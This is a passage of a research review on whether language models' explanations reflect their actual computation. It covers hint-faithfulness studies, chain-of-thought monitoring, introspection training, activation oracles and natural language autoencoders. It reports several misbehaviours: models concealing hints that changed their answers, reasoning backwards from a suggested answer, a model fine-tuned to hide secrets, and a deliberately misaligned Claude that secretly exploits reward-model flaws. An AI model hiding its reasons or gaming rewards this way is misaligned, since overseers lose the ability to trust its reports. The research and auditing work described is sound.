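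He and Wu tested purpose-built networks and one known mechanism in a small Qwen model, but not the J-space. The swaps from France to China partly answer their objection. One vector produced China's capital, language and continent in response to different questions, which is hard to explain if it carried a single finished answer. The objection still stands for numbers, where no swap succeeded at normal strength.

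## Do a model's explanations describe how it reached its answer?

Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" inside Claude changed the number of legs it gave from 8 to 6. The activations represented the animal, and the model could have named it. Explaining how the animal led to the number is harder, because that process depends largely on the weights. In the XOR network, one output weight determines whether the network computes XOR or OR, but no activation represents that weight. A network uses all its weights without having to represent any of them, so it could correctly report what it computed and still be wrong about how it did so.

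### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They approximated its feedforward layers with a transcoder of 30 million features, then mapped which features influenced which. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel pathways.

One pathway estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92. The other pathway deals only with last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. The only number within six of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the answer without either pathway carrying a digit.

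When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is partly right, since the model does use a memorised fact about 6 and 9, but it doesn't carry the 1.

An experiment on academic citations provides evidence that the model uses the last-digit feature. To predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model adds 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding last digits 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. It is less certain that the model never carries, because the researchers' approximation of the model is incomplete and satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other models also seem to use unfamiliar methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three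 mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating it.

### Why the model says it carried the 1

Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition from different signals. When the training text contains a sum, any weights that predict the right digits reduce the error, whatever method they implement. When the text explains a sum, weights reduce the error by predicting what people write, which is usually a description of the method they learned at school. Lindsey and colleagues attribute Claude's false account of how it adds to this difference.

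Ordinary training never compares the model's explanation with its calculation. An accurate explanation would have increased the training error, because hardly anyone writes that they estimated 92 and looked for a nearby number ending in 5. Later training on human ratings probably doesn't help, since the raters cannot see the model's features and the school method looks correct.

Tools that read a model's activations also find what it represents more easily than how it reached its answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour by language models and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only one of 30, so the original names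 had caused most of the errors.

The researchers then applied a tool trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions almost always included both the cause and the behaviour, but they included the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit had changed the behaviour. We would expect this if the activations represent the cause and the behaviour but the connection between them is stored in the weights. However, the tool describes the activation at one position at a time, so it may be bad at expressing relationships.

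### Planted hints

Tracing a circuit is slow, so most studies of explanations plant a cause instead. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the answer changes to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's chain of thought admits this. The result, usually called faithfulness, is

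cases where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / cases where the hint changed the answer

The best-known figures come from a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives their rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason at length. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. When the hint was a user asking "Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero.

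Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that the rate at which they acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. The models acknowledged a hint from a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the hinted option in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. The number of active parameters explained little of the difference between models.

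The rates also depend heavily on the method, as the results for DeepSeek-R1 show:

| Study | Hints | Who or what judged the reasoning | Rate for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Six kinds | A language model | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion | A language model with strict instructions | 59% |
| Young | Similar to Chen's, but more explicit | A language model | 74.8% |
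| Young | The same | Keywords, then three language models | 94.8% |

The last two rows differ only in how Young scored the answers. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model never reports following the professor's opinion. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, therefore argues that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that a single number can measure. In all of the studies, models still often leave out a hint that changed their answer.

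The same is true of newer models. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When given a simple hint, every model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. However, GPT-5.5's developer shows users only a summary of its reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the hint.

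### What a missing hint means

Reasoning that omits a hint may still describe much of what the model did. The blog post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* tested this with a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers took chains of thought that ended in the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the wrong answer.

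The hint had influenced which facts and arguments the model wrote down, and those then influenced the answer, so the written steps were not just a justification added after the model had decided. The post suggests that models write down what helps them reach an answer, such as intermediate results, and that repeating a hint already in the prompt usually doesn't help. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a transformer does many things in parallel, so any step-by-step account must leave some of them out, and that an incomplete account is not necessarily false. It also reports that in some settings, allowing more computation for answering raised the rate of mentioning hints to as much as 90%.

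A model's written reasoning is sometimes an inaccurate account of how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had got 4 as the answer. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly. It divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine (the true value is about 0.755). Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from writing 0.8, which is good evidence that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root it wrote down, and changing the suggested answer did not change its conclusion.

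### Stockings and photographs

People also give false explanations of their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked.

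Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know many of the contents of their minds, such as what they are paying attention to, but argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements and instead name causes that seem plausible. Their main evidence was that outside observers, who knew only the situation, tended to name the same causes as the participants. This implies that even a correct explanation may be only a good guess. Researchers later used the same comparison to test whether language models have privileged access.

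In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph instead. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of these swaps, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, so those features could not have been why they chose the other face.

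Claude Opus 4.1 did better in a similar experiment by Lindsey, usually disowning a word he had inserted into its reply. But a word that makes no sense in context is much easier to notice than a different face of the same general type.

### Thinking aloud

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), and later in the book *Protocol Analysis*. They argued that reports are reliable when people say what they are holding in attention at the time. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in their head can say "144", "720" and "864" as they reach each number. Reports are unreliable when the information never reached attention, when the person has forgotten it, or when the question asks for a cause. A shopper could not have learned about the effect of position from a single choice, because the effect shows up only in a comparison of many shoppers.

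Dehaene and Naccache likewise regard human introspection as genuine but largely limited to slow, serial thought. They suggest that language models may have a similar division and cite the addition case, though they say the evidence is still thin.

The division fits language models fairly well. Claude added 36 and 59 in one pass through its layers, using parallel pathways, but described its method incorrectly. Written steps are more trustworthy when a task requires the model to write out several of them. Dhoot also used hints that took some calculation to decode. Models rarely followed these hints without mentioning them, and they generally wrote out the decoding when they followed one. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work that also found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

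But a chain of thought differs somewhat from thinking aloud. A person who says "144" is reporting a thought they would have had anyway, whereas a model stores the number in the text it writes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad rather than a narrative in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. Writing a number on the scratchpad, as the model did with the cosine of 0.8, makes it available to later steps but doesn't guarantee that they use it or that the model got it in the way the text implies. Models may also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* calls "performative" reasoning.

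A model can also report some of what happens within a single pass. The spider was an intermediate step that the model didn't write down, but it was in a form the model could report, unlike computations that bypass the J-space. The useful distinction for language models may therefore be between contents in a reportable form and the processes that connect them. Writing would then be one way to put more contents into that form.

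### Three sources of a false account

A model may explain itself wrongly because it has no representation of how it reached its answer. Training doesn't necessarily reward keeping track of this, as with the hidden units for XOR. Gemma's mistake about the function could be an example. The parameter names changed its answer, but perhaps nothing in its activations represented their influence.

Alternatively, a model may have information about how it reached its answer, but that information may not reach its explanation. Many hint experiments show something close to this. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases where 12 open-weight models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. These words show that the models had registered the hint, but don't prove that they had recognised its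 influence. In another 11.8%, such words appeared in neither place, so we can't tell from the text alone whether the models had any record of the hint.

A model may also have learned to give an explanation that differs from how it reached its answer. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score answers like a reward model, which is a program that rates answers during training. GPT-4o gave higher scores to answers that didn't mention the hint's influence than to answers that did. This might explain why models trained mainly on whether their final answers are correct acknowledge the influence of hints more often than other models do. The evidence is indirect, because Chua and Evans had no access to the reward models that companies used.

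In the addition case, Claude has clearly learned to give the explanation taught in school, but it might also represent its real method. Features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" were active when it wrote 95, and later positions can retrieve information from that point. We don't know whether anything in the model represents the fact that these features *produced* the answer. A model can report at least something about how it decides, since GPT-4o's reports of its decision weights were moderately accurate.

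An experimenter could disable one of the two pathways and ask Claude again how it added the numbers. If Claude still said it had carried the 1, its explanation would not depend on the method. The model could still have a representation of the method, though, and give a learned explanation instead of reporting it.

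## Can training widen what a model is able to report?

Ordinary training does not compare a model's explanation with what the model did, but researchers can add that comparison. They measure something about a model, such as which words activate a feature or whether a hint changed an answer, and train the model to report the result. Models get much better at such reports, often after modest training. It is less clear whether they are reporting on themselves, because training may only have taught them to decode vectors.

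### Training on measurements of the model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about a fixed target model: which inputs activate a given direction in the target's residual stream, how replacing one of the target's activations changes its output, and how deleting a line such as "Hint: B" changes its answer to a multiple-choice question. The correct answers came from standard interpretability experiments.

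Before training, Qwen3-8B correctly predicted both whether a hint would change its answer and what the new answer would be in only 8.9% of cases, mostly because it almost never predicted a change. Training raised this to 83.4%. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same facts about Qwen, reached 58.1%. At predicting the effects of replaced activations, Qwen improved from 5% to 64%, and Llama reached 54.1%.

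Training also helps models report their decision weights. Singh and colleagues recount that Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on examples of accurate reports, then asked about kinds of choice the examples did not cover. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini. The weights were random, so the examples could not have revealed the weights for the new choices. The models must already have had some information about those weights, and training made them better at reporting it.

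### Self-knowledge or a shared format?

Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings. Singh and colleagues reply that this advantage comes from the architecture, because a model already works in the format of its own activations, while any other model must first learn to translate them.

The results for directions mostly support this reply. The target model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers inserted each direction into the explainer as if it were a word's initial vector. The training examples came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features. The tests used new features and whole activations, which had not appeared in training. Another language model rated the descriptions of features. The scores for whole activations are correlations, multiplied by 100, between the responses predicted from a description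 and the real responses.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (same model as the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained translation at the start | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, translation fitted in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

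Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to the target model, explained the target as well as the target explained itself. The advantage therefore comes from having similar activations, and being the same model adds little. The 70-billion-parameter model needs a table of weights to translate the target's vectors into its own format. When the researchers fitted this table beforehand to match the two models' activations, the larger model's score on whole activations nearly tripled. The score was still well below 49.7, perhaps because a linear translation is not good enough.

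Other work suggests that training can overcome the obstacle of a foreign format. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model decoded activations from larger models better than readers matched to those models did. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses an adapter that maps features from one model into the space of the model that describes them.

On hints, Qwen still beat Llama by 25 points, even though the explainer receives only the text of the question. Translation cannot explain this result, because there are no activations to translate. Self-simulation is a better explanation, since Qwen's explainer started with the target's weights and could compute what the target would answer with and without the hint. As in the self-prediction experiments, self-simulation needs no second-order representation.

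### Learning to name an injection

In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained DeepSeek-7B on concept injection, a test that Claude Opus 4.1 had passed in only about 20% of trials without special training. Fonseca Rivera added a concept vector only at the last token before the reply. The model learned to report, in a fixed sentence, that it detected an injected thought about the concept, or that it detected none if there had been no injection. Training covered 40 concepts, five wordings of the question and four injection strengths.

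Before training, the model detected and named the injected concept in one of 240 trials. It also raised false alarms in 4 of 60 trials without an injection, compared with none in 60 after training. The trained model detected 95% of injections of 20 new concepts at every strength. At the weakest strength, it named the new concept in 85% of trials, compared with 95% for the training concepts, so most of the skill transferred. At the strongest, it named only 55% of the new concepts and often got stuck repeating itself.

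Some of these results are less impressive than they look. The trials without an injection seem to have reused the five training questions, to which the model had already learned to answer no. The training sentence also mentions detection before naming the concept, so the model could hardly have used a different order. Fonseca Rivera nonetheless takes this order as a sign that the model recognises the injection internally.

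The task also has an easy solution. The vector for "volcano" probably makes the model more likely to say "volcano" anyway, so training may only have taught it to put the more likely word into a set sentence. Fonseca Rivera accepts that the model may be decoding vectors this way, and does not claim that the model represents its own state.

Singh and colleagues studied models that had not been fine-tuned for the task because fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task without revealing any general capacity. They mention a later 32-billion-parameter model that reached 95.5% detection with no false alarms, but that accuracy could still come from a task-specific mechanism. They also expect that training could teach models to tell an injection from a strange prompt, so passing their three-way test would be weaker evidence of a general capacity in a model trained for it.

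Testing abilities that the training did not target would give better evidence. Fonseca Rivera did not run Lindsey's other experiments, such as asking whether the model had meant to say an out-of-place word. If training on injections improved performance on those too, a narrow decoding trick would be a poor explanation. Macar and colleagues got a large gain by training just one vector, which suggests that Gemma, at least, already had most of the necessary machinery.

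### New words for a frozen model

Neologism learning also trains a single vector, the initial vector of a made-up word, and leaves all the model's weights unchanged. John Hewitt describes an early case in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*. The researchers collected very short answers to various requests, added "Give me a ~concept answer" to each request, and adjusted the vector for "~concept" until Gemma 3 4B tended to answer that way. They then asked the model for synonyms of the new word.

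One of its suggestions was "lack", which looked like a mistake, but when the researchers asked Gemma for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", it replied with little more than a list of three ingredients. Asking for a single sentence did not produce the same terse tone. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave an unusually brief recipe when asked for a "lack answer". Hewitt calls such words machine-only synonyms. The check, known as plug-in evaluation, is a good one because it tests a model's definition by its effect on behaviour, whether or not the definition makes sense to a person.

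Gemma can also give longer definitions. After the researchers trained a word on incorrect answers, it described them as showing a complete lack of understanding of the prompt. (The word "lack" again, so perhaps Gemma tends to produce it for any odd vector.)

Because the weights are frozen, Gemma's ability to define the new word must rely on mechanisms it had before training. But the word is part of the input, and explaining its meaning is different from detecting one's own internal state. The method also doesn't guarantee that the word's vector matches a concept the model already used. Hewitt says nobody has yet worked out when such definitions succeed.

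### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

Another approach leaves the target model alone and trains a second model to read its activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations from another run. The oracle's prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation v. After the second layer, the researchers change the oracle's own activation h at that position to

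h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

so that the added vector is always as long as the one already there. Training used about a million examples. The oracle answered questions about a conversation's hidden instructions, classified texts, and predicted the words before or after the activations.

Some tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the next-best tool that used the model's internals. For secret instructions hidden in code, the oracle scored 59% and the next-best such tool 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret, though, methods that didn't use the model's internals did better than the oracle.

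A natural language autoencoder needs no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the target model, and training minimises the average of

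‖h − R(z)‖²

The formula does not require z to be readable, so the researchers began by training both parts on summaries of the preceding text. This was enough to explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised the figure to 60–80%. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

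Editing a description can also change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. Claude then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description had captured something the model used.

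### Could the text alone be enough?

Because an activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it, a model trained to read activations might recover the text and answer from that, using its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this on earlier methods of the same type in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* The benchmark questions were about facts such as the currency of a country named in the text. A model trained to read Llama 3's activations averaged 64%. Llama 3 itself also averaged 64% when given the text and the question without the activations, as did a version in which one model reconstructed the text from the activations and Llama 3 answered from the reconstruction.

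In another experiment, researchers gave the reader model knowledge that the target model lacked. The reader often answered from that knowledge, so a correct description may come from the reader's knowledge, not the target's.

The first objection doesn't apply to the secret-word results, because the word is nowhere in the text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to avoid the same objection. Among other changes, they trained oracles on questions about how a chain of thought would continue, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. Their oracles scored 0.435, where chance is 0, compared with 0.244 for the original recipe. They also found that on one yes-or-no task, the original oracle kept answering no and was right only 50% of the time, even though the difference between its yes and no logits ranked the cases well.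 Like the models that denied injections, it had information that its answers didn't reflect.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the best reply to the text-only objection. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, using either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight of Qwen's own activations from reading it. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. It had apparently picked up these facts but could not state them when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, inferred them from the text more accurately, so the text did contain the information. The verbaliser may simply have become a better judge of writing during training. Training a copy for as long on the texts,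 without activations, would test this.

The objection about the reader's own knowledge is harder to dismiss for Anthropic's audit of a deliberately misaligned model. The model's developers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study of flaws in reward models, then taught it to exploit those flaws secretly. Without seeing the training data, AI auditors could find the root of the problem with an autoencoder, but not reliably with other tools. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information about the study.

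Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because autoencoders trained on a later layer started with the same knowledge but did not mention reward models. A verbaliser built from the original Haiku would settle the question. This looks feasible, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders usually still work on lightly fine-tuned versions of their model.

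### Descriptions that identify without explaining

A description can allow good reconstruction without being a good explanation. If it were just a serial number, the reconstructor could recover the activation perfectly, but a reader would learn nothing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that only the initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting from it keep the descriptions in fluent English. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

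The descriptions also contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims repeated at several positions were more often true. Bai, in *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, reports a test on a Qwen model that was about to write stories. A language model extracted predictions from the descriptions, and 39.2% of them did not match the story. In the same study, a newly trained activation oracle justified an answer by citing the "structured format" and the mention of a layer, which were features of the oracle's own prompt and not of anything the target model had read.

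Longer training does not reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first 100 steps, descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about mathematical methods, even as reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims during a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

Descriptions of causes did not improve after those 100 steps. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last one wrong, they tried to tell from the description whether the mark had caused the error. None of their improvements to the method helped with this. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what would have happened otherwise.

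Yet Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen to predict the effect of a hint with 83.4% accuracy. The two results are consistent if knowledge of causes depends on the weights. An explainer with nearly the same weights and the whole question can work through it with and without the hint, while a reader given one activation has only the outcome of the case that happened. Training can therefore widen what a model is able to report about causes, but probably only if the model can rerun the process.

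### Whose report is it?

The method in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* widens what people can find out about Claude without changing what Claude can report. The paper describes the method as training Claude to explain its own activations, and the verbaliser starts as a copy of Claude. But an experimenter has to give the verbaliser the activation, and its description never gets back to the original model, which would still report that it carries the 1 when it adds.

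The separation may help auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that training rewards the verbaliser for describing the whole activation, so its descriptions may be honest even when the target model's own statements would not be. For Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions mentioned that a scenario looked like a test far more often than the model's own output did. These mentions became less frequent when the researchers made the scenarios more realistic, as one would expect if they tracked a real suspicion. But some information may be in a form that neither the model nor a copy of it can put into words. For example, a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

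DeepSeek-7B's trained reports are more plausibly self-reports, because the same network receives the injection and produces the answer in a single run. The explainers that Li, Guo and colleagues trained are a borderline case. They start with the target model's weights, but they receive vectors as outside input, like words in a prompt. Training also changes the explainer but not the target, so even a perfect explainer describes the model it was before training.
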